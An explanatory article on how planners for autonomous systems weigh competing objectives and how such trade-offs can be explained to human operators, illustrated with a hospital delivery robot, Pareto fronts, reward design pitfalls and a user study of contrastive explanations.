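# Explaining trade-offs in multi-objective probabilistic planning to human operators of autonomous systems

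## What the planner weighs and what its operator must judge

Multi-objective probabilistic planning is the area of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions when their results are uncertain and more than one goal matters. A delivery robot should be quick and avoid hitting people. A reservoir manager wants water for farms in the dry season and no floods on the lake shore. Usually no plan is best for every goal, so the planner, the software that computes the plan, does worse on one goal to do better on another.

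The operator supervises the autonomous system, can approve, reject or change its plans, and often has to answer for the result. Operators typically haven't built the planner or chosen the numbers it uses. Explaining a trade-off means showing the operator what the plan gives up, what it gains and why the planner chose that exchange. The explanation has worked if the operator can then tell a plan that suits the purpose from one that doesn't.

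### Four ways to the ward

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It should arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep away from patients' private rooms. Each of these goals is expressed as an objective, a quantity the planner tries to minimize (or, in other problems, maximize). *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses a similar indoor robot, with travel time, collisions and intrusiveness as its objectives.

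The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the robot's location and speed setting), actions (drive to the next junction, change speed), the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and costs. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state. For example, the model must include the probability that the robot hits something if it drives at full speed down a cluttered corridor. Much of the literature uses rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) points out that this is only a change of sign.

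A fixed list of moves would be a poor plan for the robot, because nobody knows in advance whether it will bump into a trolley on the way. The planner therefore produces a policy, a rule giving the action to take in each state. There are a great many of these. With two possible actions in each of only twenty states, there are already more than a million policies that assign one action to each state. Suppose, to keep things manageable, that the hospital's layout leaves four:

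| Policy | Mean minutes | Chance of a collision | Private rooms passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 8% | 3 | 16 |
| Middle | 8 | 3% | 1 | 12 |
| Detour | 10.5 | 2% | 1 | 13.5 |
| Long | 12 | 1% | 0 | 13 |

The minutes are expected values: averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A single run by Middle may be quicker or slower than 8 minutes. The collision column is an expected value too, though it doesn't look like one. At most one collision can happen per run, so the expected number of collisions by Middle is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.03, the same figure as the chance of having one. (If the robot could collide twice in a run, the two figures would come apart.)

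To compute an expected value the planner works through the policy state by state. Write $J_i(s)$ for the expected total of objective $i$ from state $s$ until the delivery is done. Under a policy $\pi$,

$$J_i(s) = c_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J_i(s').$$

In words, the expected minutes remaining are the minutes this move should take plus the average of the minutes remaining from the possible next states. The same equation, with a different $c_i$, gives the collisions and the rooms. A plain total makes sense here because a delivery ends. For tasks that never end, planners use a long-run average per step or a discounted sum in which later steps count for less.

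### Weights, limits and dominance

The most common way to choose between policies is to combine each policy's three numbers into a weighted sum. Each objective gets a weight, which sets how much one unit of it adds to the total. For the hospital robot, the weights are 1 for a minute, 100 for a collision and 1 for a private room. Middle's total is then 8 + 100 × 0.03 + 1 = 12, the lowest in the table, so the planner picks it.

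This method is attractive mostly because it simplifies computation. A weighted sum of costs is itself a cost, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a single objective, which standard algorithms can solve. But the weights also set exchange rates between the objectives. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, and the ratio of 100 to 1 commits the hospital to accepting up to 100 minutes of extra delivery time for each collision avoided. For a single run, that is up to one minute for each percentage point reduction in collision risk. Quite possibly, nobody at the hospital has ever considered this rate, let alone agreed to it. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object on this ground to the usual practice, in which an engineer tunes the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer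 has to guess both what other people prefer and how the behaviour will respond to the weights.

A hospital might prefer to set a constraint, a limit that any acceptable policy has to respect. For example, a limit of 2% on the chance of a collision would rule out Direct and Middle. If the planner still minimises the total cost, it now picks Long, at 13. If it minimises only minutes under the same limit, it picks Detour.

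Some comparisons need neither weights nor limits. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Middle would dominate a fifth route that took 9 minutes, had a 4% chance of a collision and passed two rooms. The operator could reject that route whatever the hospital's priorities, as long as quicker, safer and more private all count as improvements. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. All four policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, because each is better than every other on at least one objective. The objectives alone therefore give only a partial ordering, and choosing among these four requires somebody's preferences.

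### Detour and the coin flip

The planner picked Detour only under a constraint. No set of positive weights would have made it pick Detour, which is odd because the policy is safer than Middle, faster than Long and dominated by neither.

To see why, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery and takes Middle on heads and Long on tails. Over many deliveries it averages 10 minutes, a 2% chance of a collision and half a private room. Detour takes 10.5 minutes, with the same 2% and a whole room. The coin flip therefore dominates Detour, and its total is lower under any positive weights. But the coin flip's total is the average of Middle's and Long's, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. At least one of Middle and Long must therefore have a total no higher than the coin flip's, and so lower than Detour's. With the robot's actual weights, the coin flip totals 12.5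 and Detour 13.5. If a minute and a room each have a weight of 1, Detour comes closest to winning when the collision weight is raised to 150. Middle and Long then both total 13.5, and Detour totals 14.5.

The coin flip is a randomised policy, meaning that it chooses its action by chance in at least one state. A deterministic policy, like the four in the table, always takes the same action in the same state. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal can depend on whether randomised policies are allowed, so Grand-Clément defines Pareto-optimality within a class of policies. Detour, for example, is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies but not when the planner may randomise.

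The same geometry applies beyond the hospital example. Each policy can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per objective. Grand-Clément proves that randomising fills in the space between the deterministic points, so the achievable averages form their convex hull (the shape of a skin stretched tightly around them). Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describe the Pareto-optimal part of that surface for tasks without an end. Its corners are deterministic policies, each the best choice for some set of positive weights. Neighbouring corners differ in what they do in exactly one state, and a policy that randomises in that state can reach any point on the edge between them. The coin may have to be biased, because the two policies can return to the state at different rates. In the hospital example, Middle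 and Long are corners, the coin flip is halfway along the edge between them, and Detour lies slightly behind that edge.

No policy can lie beyond such a surface. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley, gives an argument by contradiction: a policy beyond the surface would be the best choice for some set of weights, and so would already be part of the surface. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, as a consequence, weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies are randomised, but can miss some when policies are deterministic.

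A hospital whose robot makes hundreds of deliveries a week might reasonably toss the coin instead of using Detour. But the 10 minutes is an average, and a nurse waiting for one box gets either the 8-minute policy or the 12-minute one. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a system that chose their medicines at random, and they would rule out a reservoir policy with any chance of opening the gates and draining the lake, however good its other outcomes. Grand-Clément adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how to explain this to practitioners. Sukkerd and colleagues use only deterministic policies because the robot carries out its plan only once and a deterministic plan is simpler to describe.

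These seem good reasons, at least where a person has to approve each plan. But they make Detour a real option again, and perhaps the one the operator wants, while a planner that uses weighted sums will never propose it. One remedy is to add a constraint. Qiu and colleagues favour another, called Tchebycheff scalarisation. For each objective, it takes the gap between a policy's value and the best value any policy could achieve, and multiplies that gap by a weight. The policy's score is the largest of the results (leaving aside a small constant in the formula), and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest score. The best values in the hospital are 5 minutes, 1% and no rooms. With weights of 1 per minute, 5 per percentage point of collision risk and 1 per room, Detour scores 5.5, Long 7, Middle 10 and Direct 35, so the planner chooses Detour. With suitable weights, this method can select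 any Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. However, the score is no longer a sum of costs, so the planner can't solve the problem as an ordinary MDP, and Qiu and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

### What the operator has to decide

When the planner proposes Middle, the operator must decide whether to approve it. According to Sukkerd and colleagues, a sound decision requires determining either that the plan is the best available one by the operator's own preferences, or that another available plan would be better. This is difficult mainly because the operator has to know what the alternatives are. An operator who approves Middle because a 3% chance of a collision sounds low, or rejects it because 3% sounds high, hasn't assessed the trade-off. To do that, the operator also needs to know that the next safer policy takes two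 and a half minutes longer.

The operator needs to know more to override the plan. To send the robot by Long instead, the operator needs to have that alternative in mind and know that it takes four minutes longer but lowers the risk by two percentage points and avoids one private room.

In other settings, the planner computes several policies and the operator chooses among them. Hayes and colleagues call this the decision support scenario and recommend it when preferences are hard to state in advance, as when farmers, lakeside businesses and residents all have a stake in how a reservoir is run. No one has to express preferences as numbers, but the operator has to compare policies on several objectives at once, which is easy for a handful of policies but impractical for thousands.

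Resetting the weights gives the operator the broadest influence over the plan but the least direct control. Changing a weight changes the problem the planner solves, and the effect on behaviour can be hard to foresee. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, doubling the weight on a power station's output needn't double the output. Similarly, an operator who wants Detour could keep adjusting the hospital robot's weights without getting it.

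The objectives may also turn out to be wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller whose planner treats pollution as a single objective. Someone reviews a map of the results, notices high pollution around a school, and splits the objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places, a distinction that no adjustment of the old weights could have expressed.

### Why the choice is hard to read from outside

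An operator standing in the corridor sees very little of what the planner weighs. Suppose the robot turns left at the lifts. The turn does no harm and takes no longer than a right turn, but the choice matters because of the crowded passage two junctions further on and what the policy would have the robot do there. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, identify this as a central obstacle, since people have no ready intuition for the probability of an event several decisions away. The planner also can't simply print out its working, because a problem can have too many states. One problem in the paper, advising students on which courses to take, has 117.4 million.

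Watching more runs helps only a little. If runs are independent, an operator who watches twenty deliveries has about a 54% chance of seeing no collisions under Middle and about an 82% chance under Long. A clean record is therefore the more likely result under either policy, even though Middle has three times the collision risk of Long. A single collision wouldn't show that Middle was a bad choice either, since the planner accepted a 3% risk in exchange for some other benefit.

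Minutes, collisions and private rooms have no common unit, so someone must assign weights before they can be added, and the resulting total isn't an observable quantity. Khan and colleagues make the same point about MDPs in general, where the numbers mostly represent preferences among states rather than something tangible such as money or time. If the planner reports a total of 12 for Middle and 13 for Long, the operator learns which is lower but not why.

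Hayes and colleagues illustrate what a single number conceals with a household robot that has smashed a vase. Its owner asks why it didn't swerve. A robot with one all-purpose objective can reply only that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451. A robot that keeps its objectives separate can reply that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase, but would have raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then question either the estimate or the weights. Perhaps the robot overestimated the risk to the dog. Or perhaps the estimate was right but the weights were wrong, because the owner would gladly have accepted a 0.5% chance of a harmless bump. The hospital's operator needs the same separation, because a total of 12 doesn't show which of the two is wrong. An operator who doubts that Middle's risk is really 3% needs better data about the corridor,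 while one who doubts that a collision is worth only 100 minutes needs a different weight.

### Origins

Work on this problem began with power-plant operators, who must take in a great deal of information and act on it quickly in an emergency. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) give this as their motive in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. (A factored MDP describes each state by a set of variables, such as steam flow and drum pressure.) Their training assistant took its recommended actions from an MDP and pointed out the variable that mattered most at that moment. *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, also by Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, describes a trial in which trainees who had received explanations later did better when working without the assistant than trainees who had received none. However, the trial had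 only ten participants, and a human expert had written the explanations. In 2009 Khan and colleagues automated the writing for factored MDPs in any domain, by searching for the smallest set of facts about future rewards that proves the recommended action is best. When they showed the results to 37 computer science students, the students kept asking instead why the recommended action was better than the one they preferred. An answer to the question "why this rather than that?" is called a contrastive explanation. *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2018) applies the idea to planners with several objectives. Its method reports a plan's value on each objective and then justifies the plan by the trade-offs it makes between them.

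## Stating the objectives in terms the operator can check

To report a plan's value on each objective in terms the operator understands, a planner needs more than an ordinary cost function, which gives only one number for each action in each state. Suppose that under Middle the hospital robot drives through the crowded passage beyond the lifts, which takes 1.4 minutes and carries a 2% chance of a collision. With the hospital's weights, this move has a cost of 1.4 + 100 × 0.02 = 3.4. If the model stores only the 3.4, nobody can recover the time or the collision risk from it, because a safe move that took 3.4 minutes would have the same cost.

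Printing the formula with its terms separated is of limited help. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives such a formula for a similar robot: 0.8 times the utility of travel time, plus 0.1 times that of safety, plus 0.1 times that of intrusiveness. But the 0.8 multiplies a converted score, not minutes, so an operator can't work out from it how much delay the planner would accept to avoid a collision. It also describes two policies in plain language next to the formula, one of them as shorter, more intrusive and rather safe, and an operator can at least dispute these descriptions.

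Some terms in a cost function don't measure anything the operator wants. Designers often add rewards or penalties for behaviour they expect to help, a practice called reward shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its policy by trial and error, and found shaping in 13. One rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and another penalised lane changes. "Minimise lane changes" would sound like a goal to a passenger, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to avoid an accident. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated shaping terms from the real objectives.

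### Attributes behind each number

Sukkerd and colleagues build the meaning of each number into the model from the start. They give every state variable and action in a factored MDP a type, and each type has attributes. In their navigation example, a state variable of type Location has an ID and an Area, which is public, semi-private or private. An action of type MoveTo has a Distance attribute and an Obstacle attribute, which records whether obstacles on the path are absent, sparse or dense.

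Each objective is then a function of these attributes. Distance affects travel time, obstacle density affects collisions, and the type of area affects intrusiveness. Each function supplies the $c_i$ in the equation for $J_i$, so the model keeps the plan's expected travel time in minutes, collisions and intrusiveness separate, even though the planner minimises their weighted sum. The designer also supplies a vocabulary that links the objectives to words people in the building use, and the software inserts these words and the figures into sentence templates.

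An operator who can see the attributes can check where a figure comes from. If two of Middle's three percentage points of collision risk come from the crowded passage, and the porters cleared that passage last week, the operator knows which entry in the model is out of date. Garlan lists this kind of traceability, from a measure back to the models that contribute to it, among the elements an explanation needs. It requires extra work from the designer, and the explanation can't include distinctions that the attributes lack. If the model records clutter but not people, for example, the explanation can't show the risk of hitting a trolley separately from the risk of hitting a patient.

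### Counts, measurements and invented scales

Sukkerd and colleagues sort objectives into three kinds, because each needs its own wording. Collisions are events that can be counted, so the explanation gives an expected number, such as "the expected number of collisions is 0.8". Travel time is a standard measurement, so the explanation gives an amount in a familiar unit, such as 10 minutes. Intrusiveness is a non-standard measurement. No instrument measures it, so the designer invents a scale with a penalty for each degree of intrusion.

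Decision analysts have a similar classification. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* distinguishes natural, proxy and constructed measures, and recommends that any measure be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Even a simple count can be ambiguous. "Collision" might or might not include brushing against a curtain, so the operator and the designer need to agree on what it means.

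Invented scales cause more trouble. So far the hospital has avoided them by counting only private rooms. Suppose it also objects, though less strongly, to the robot driving past shared bays, and the designer gives each bay 1 point and each private room 3. If Middle passes one private room and no bays, and Long passes four bays and no private rooms, Middle scores 3 for intrusiveness and Long scores 4.

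An operator can do very little with a score of 3, because it has no unit and could stand for either one private room or three bays. Even the order of the two policies depends on a number the designer made up. If a private room had 5 points, which still ranks it as worse than a bay, Middle would score 5 and Long 4, making Long the less intrusive policy. Abbas and Hupman (2023), in *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, study the same problem in a widely used decision method that scores each option on several criteria and weights the scores. They find that the ranking of the options is sensitive to the constructed scale except in limited cases, and that adding criteria or options makes it more sensitive.

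Sukkerd and colleagues therefore report the expected number of times each degree of severity occurs, rather than the total, and describe the degrees in words. For one plan, the robot is expected to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. In the hospital, the operator would learn that Middle is very intrusive at one location and that Long is somewhat intrusive at four. Anyone following the robot could count these events, and the counts stay the same whether a private room is given 3 points or 5.

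Even with the report fixed this way, the planner adds up the invented points when it chooses a policy, so the designer's view that one private room is as bad as three bays still affects the result. That view is an exchange rate like any other weight, so the operator needs to see it too.

### Objectives that nobody listed

A planner does not take into account any outcome that its cost function omits. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward covers progress but not the passengers' experience. Such a car may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways its passengers dislike.

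Asking people for a complete list doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had business students write down what mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had already made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 objectives. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, including 7.6 they hadn't thought of themselves. That figure may overstate the problem, because ticking a plausible item is easy. But 71% of the students had also missed at least one objective they later ranked among their own top five, and easy ticking is a less likely explanation for that. A committee listing objectives for a hospital robot probably won't do much better.

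A robot can sometimes ask a person about their objectives. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks the person about them by name. However, it chooses from a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about a concern that isn't on the list.

Other concerns are hard to put into words. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) suggests explaining features and their weights when there are only a few and people can interpret them, and demonstrating behaviour when they can't. Behaviour can also reveal a missing objective, if two plans with similar scores do noticeably different things.

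### When similar scores hide different behaviour

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, look for such pairs in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an algorithm typically learns a set of policies and a person picks one. The person usually sees only each policy's scores on the objectives. The scores of the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, note that explanation methods for this field are scarce and mostly help people choose a policy, for instance by summarising the available ones.

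Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in discounted problems, neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in a single state's action. Luo and Pappas found the same for tasks without an end. Neighbours can still behave differently, because a single different action at the junction by the lifts can send the robot through another wing.

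Mone and colleagues built a small test case, Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure, to show the problem. A submarine moves around a grid and trades the value of the treasure it reaches against the time it takes. Treasures lie on both sides of the starting point, so two policies can have nearly the same value and time while one goes left and the other right. If the waters on the left are closed to the vessel, and the designers didn't know this or forgot it, the person choosing a policy couldn't tell from these scores that one of them enters closed waters.

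They call this mismatch objective-behaviour misalignment. Their definition places each policy in two spaces, one for its scores and one for its behaviour, and looks for two symptoms. One is that some policy's $k$ nearest neighbours by score are not its $k$ nearest by behaviour. The other is that the ratio

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j \text{ in behaviour}}{\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j \text{ in scores}}$$

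varies a lot across neighbouring pairs. The definition doesn't specify how much is a lot, and a large set of policies will nearly always contain a few swapped neighbours. In practice, then, misalignment is a matter of degree.

The workflow for finding it has three steps:

1. Compute or train a set of Pareto-optimal policies and record 50 runs of each.
2. Pass each run, as a sequence of states and actions, through a neural network trained to place similar runs close together. The network reduces a run to three numbers, and the average over a policy's runs gives its position in behaviour space.
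3. Compare the two spaces, using two summary measures, a scatter plot and videos of the policies in action.

Both summary measures come from one formula. For $N$ policies and two spaces $A$ and $B$,

$$Q_k(A \to B) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \big(r_A(i,j) - k\big),$$

where the inner sum covers the policies $j$ that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in $B$ but not in $A$, and $r_A(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by closeness to $i$ in $A$. With $k = 2$, the value used in the experiments, a policy that is among the two nearest in $B$ but only tenth nearest in $A$ adds a penalty of 8. A result of 1 means that the neighbourhoods match perfectly.

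For trustworthiness, $A$ is scores and $B$ is behaviour, so it falls when policies that behave alike have very different scores. For continuity, $A$ and $B$ are swapped, so it falls when policies with similar scores behave differently. Low continuity is the greater risk for an operator who chooses policies by their scores.

| Test problem | Objectives | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
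| Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure, time | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure, time | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | Speed, effort | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | Distance, jump height, effort | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the smooth version of the treasure problem, all the treasures lie along one descending curve, so scores and behaviour change together, and both measures correctly come out near 1. The algorithm found 80 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 160 for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, both of which have continuous movements.

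Hopper's 0.95 is an average, but the operator will use one policy, so the scatter plot is more useful here. Each point is a pair of neighbouring policies, plotted by their distance in scores and their distance in behaviour. Pairs that are close in scores but far apart in behaviour are the ones to inspect. In one such pair for Hopper, one policy makes aggressive jumps and often loses its balance, while the other makes smaller, more careful movements. For HalfCheetah, Mone and colleagues watched the most suspicious pair and found the differences hard to see.

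A moderate gap in the plot may come from the network rather than the policies. In the smooth treasure problem, all the points should coincide, but the network spread the behavioural distances between 0.2 and 0.55. The method also has to order the policies before it can pair neighbours, and ordering them gets harder with three or more objectives.

The workflow produces a list of pairs for a person to review. Mone and colleagues state that it can't determine whether a difference matters or whether the objectives are adequate, since both depend on what the people affected want. It also misses problems that all the policies share, because it works by comparing policies with each other. If every policy took the submarine through closed waters, there would be no difference to flag.

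### Checks for the designer

Before deployment, a designer can ask how the operator would verify each objective after a delivery. The robot's clock shows how many minutes the delivery took, the bumper log and staff reports show the collisions, and the position log shows which private rooms the robot entered. No record, however, could confirm an intrusiveness score of 3. A shaping term such as "stay near the middle of the corridor" would pass this check, so the designer should also ask whether anyone wants the quantity for its own sake.

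Expected values take longer to verify. If the 3% estimate is right, a thousand deliveries by Middle should produce about 30 collisions, and 50 would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. At 300 deliveries a week, the operator could check this within a month. The risk can also be stated in more familiar terms, as about nine collisions a week.

Knox and colleagues made a similar conversion for nine of the driving papers, calculating how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average before each reward function scored driving above staying parked. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. In a simpler check, they compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

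The designer should also check whether plans with similar scores behave alike. With only a few routes, a map is enough for this. Suppose a variant of the Middle route also takes 8 minutes, has a 3% chance of a collision and passes one private room, but cuts through the emergency department's waiting area. The planner scores the two routes equally. If the operator objects to one, the designer has found a missing objective and can either add it or forbid that route.

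## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the alternatives

To judge Middle, the operator has to know what else the robot could do. Sukkerd and colleagues' software selects alternatives by a rule, because there are usually far too many to show them all and a random handful could easily miss the ones that matter. For each objective, the software finds the best policy that does noticeably better than the planner's choice on that objective, then reports what the operator would gain and lose by switching.

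### Three alternatives to Middle

The software repeats four steps for each objective:

1. Take the chosen policy's value on the objective and subtract a required improvement. The result is a limit.
2. Cut the objective's weight to a small fraction of its usual value.
3. Among the policies that meet the limit, find the one with the lowest total cost under the new weights.
4. Put the differences between that policy and the chosen one into a fixed sentence.

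For Middle, a limit of 7 minutes leaves only Direct, and a limit of no private rooms leaves only Long. A limit of 2% on collisions leaves both Detour and Long. If the collision weight drops from 100 to 1, the software picks Detour, because Detour totals 10.5 + 0.02 + 1 = 11.52 and Long totals 12 + 0.01 + 0 = 12.01.

With the original weights, the software would have picked Long, by 13 to 13.5. Cutting the weight makes sense because the limit already guarantees the improvement in safety, and the alternative should now give up as little as possible elsewhere. The weight must stay above zero, though. Suppose the robot could also take a slower, 6-minute version of Direct with the same risk and the same three rooms. If time had zero weight, the two versions would tie at 11, and the software might offer the operator the slower one. Any positive weight on time breaks the tie and ensures that no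 other deterministic policy dominates the alternative.

The fixed sentence has gaps for the improvement, the alternative policy and the deterioration, and ends by restating the gains and losses without figures. Filled in for the hospital, in the first person that the template uses, the three explanations read:

> I could cut the expected time from 8 minutes to 5 by taking Direct, but this would raise the chance of a collision from 3% to 8% and take me past three private rooms instead of one. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra risk and intrusion.

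> I could lower the chance of a collision from 3% to 2% by taking Detour instead. However, this would raise the expected time from 8 minutes to 10.5. I decided not to do that because the lower risk is not worth the extra time.

> I could avoid private rooms altogether and lower the chance of a collision from 3% to 1% by taking Long instead, but this would raise the expected time from 8 minutes to 12. I decided against it because the extra privacy and safety are not worth the extra time.

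A map shows the operator where each route goes. When no policy can improve on the plan's value for an objective, the explanation states that this value is already the best possible. If the planner had chosen Long, for example, the operator would learn that no route is safer or more private.

The words "not worth" reflect the planner's weights, which the operator may disagree with. The contrast with Detour shows that these weights make a one-point reduction in collision risk worth less than two and a half minutes, but it doesn't show that the actual rate is one minute. An operator who would gladly wait two and a half minutes for that reduction can still tell that the weights don't match their own priorities.

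### Solving for an alternative

You can do step 3 by reading down the table when there are only four policies, but when there are millions, the software needs a way to find the best one without listing them all. Sukkerd and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is a weighted sum and some variables must be whole numbers.

The main variables are the occupation measures $x_{sa}$. Each is the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ during one delivery. If the robot reaches the lifts once on every delivery and turns left there half the time, then $x_{\text{lifts, left}} = 0.5$. These variables are convenient because they turn any expected total into a weighted sum. The expected minutes, for instance, are the minutes each move takes multiplied by how often the robot makes it, added up over all moves. The program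 therefore looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a),$$

where $C^{(i)}$ is the planner's cost function with the weight of objective $i$ reduced.

Not every set of numbers describes a possible delivery, so the program needs flow constraints. Write $out(s) = \sum_a x_{sa}$ for the expected number of departures from a state and $in(s) = \sum_{s'}\sum_{a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s'a}$ for the expected number of arrivals. Then

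$$out(s_0) - in(s_0) = 1, \qquad out(s) - in(s) = 0, \qquad \sum_{g} in(g) = 1.$$

The robot starts once, in state $s_0$ at the pharmacy. It leaves every state along the way as often as it enters that state, and arrives once at a goal state $g$ on the ward.

Another group of constraints allows only one action per state. Each pair of a state and an action has a binary variable $\Delta_{sa}$, which is either 0 or 1 and works like a switch:

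$$x_{sa} \le X\,\Delta_{sa}, \qquad \sum_{a} \Delta_{sa} \le 1.$$

$X$ is a constant at least as large as any $x_{sa}$ can be. The robot can use an action only if its switch is on, and each state can have only one switch on. Finally, the bound requires the improvement:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{sa}\, c_i(s,a) \le \theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the limit from step 1. Once a solver has found the best values, the alternative policy takes, in each state the robot can reach, the one action whose $x_{sa}$ is above zero.

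Without the switches, this would be an ordinary linear program, which is generally much easier to solve. But with a 2% limit on collisions, its solution would be the coin flip between Middle and Long, which dominates Detour. If Middle turns left at the lifts and Long turns right, the coin flip gives each turn an $x_{sa}$ of 0.5, so both switches would have to be on, which the constraint forbids. With the switches, the program returns Detour instead, so the explanation can show the operator a policy that a weighted sum never selects.

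For tasks that never end, Sukkerd and colleagues give a second program, which bounds long-run averages instead of totals. It needs extra variables for states the system passes through before settling into a recurring pattern.

### How large an improvement to require

Suppose the hospital opens a side door, creating a fifth route that takes 7.8 minutes, has a 3.3% chance of a collision and passes one private room. Middle still has the lowest total, at 12 against 12.1 for the new route. If the software requires an improvement of only 0.1 minutes, it returns the side-door route. The operator is then told that the robot could save 12 seconds in exchange for 0.3 percentage points of risk, but isn't told about Direct. This explanation is true, but the operator learns little from it about the choice the hospital faces. Requiring an improvement of one minute avoids the problem, because only Direct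 is that much quicker than Middle.

Setting too strict a limit also fails. No route takes 4 minutes or less, so the program has no solution with that limit, and an operator might conclude that no route is quicker than Middle.

Sukkerd and colleagues' remedy is a soft constraint, which lets a policy miss the limit at a price. The program gets a new variable $v_i$ for the size of the miss and adds a penalty $\phi_i(v_i)$ to the cost it minimises. In place of the bound it uses

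$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{sa}\, c_i(s,a) \le D_i, \qquad \sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{sa}\, c_i(s,a) - v_i \le \theta_i, \qquad v_i \ge 0,$$

where $D_i$ is the chosen policy's own value. An alternative may fall short of the limit, then, but may not be worse than the chosen policy on the objective it was meant to improve.

The penalty needs tuning, because if it is too small the software can end up comparing the chosen plan with itself. With the original four routes and a limit of 4 minutes, Direct misses the limit by 1 minute and Middle by 4. Detour and Long are slower than Middle and can be ruled out. Leaving aside the small remaining weight on time, Direct's other costs come to 11 and Middle's to 4. A penalty of 3 per minute brings the totals to 14 for Direct and 16 for Middle, so the software picks Direct as the alternative. A penalty of 2 brings them to 13 and 12, so it picks Middle, the plan it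 was meant to explain. This is less likely if the penalty grows with the square of the miss, because Middle's 4 minutes then add sixteen times as much as Direct's 1. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of limit and penalty to each application, and suggest that the limit might come from a user's question, such as whether the robot could arrive within 7 minutes.

The required improvement also determines which policy represents an objective. If the limit on collisions were 1% instead of 2%, the software would return Long for both safety and privacy, and the explanation would omit Detour.

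### The user study

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people judge a robot's plan. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant had completed more than 50,000 tasks and had passed a test on applying a set of costs to a plan.

Each participant received a cost profile to adopt as their own preferences. The profile put a dollar amount on each objective, such as $1 per second of travel time. Participants then looked at three building maps, each with a route the robot proposed. For each route, they said whether it was the best available under their cost profile and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The 16 profiles had three scenarios each, making 48 items. The robot had planned half of the routes with the participant's cost profile, so those were the best available, and the other half with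 randomly drawn weights, so that a better route existed.

The control group saw the proposed route on the map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three alternatives, with the contrast sentences. As a check, all participants calculated the total cost of each proposed plan and judged an extra scenario with an easy answer. The researchers excluded seven people who failed these checks. This left 49 people in the control group and 50 in the explanation group, who gave 297 answers in total.

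Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so people weren't 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper words it that way. The regression coefficients can be converted into ordinary chances. For a typical participant and item, the log-odds of a correct answer start at 0.75. Explanations add 1.34, and a misaligned plan (one that doesn't fit the participant's preferences) subtracts 1.01. A log-odds of $z$ corresponds to a chance of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives:

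| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

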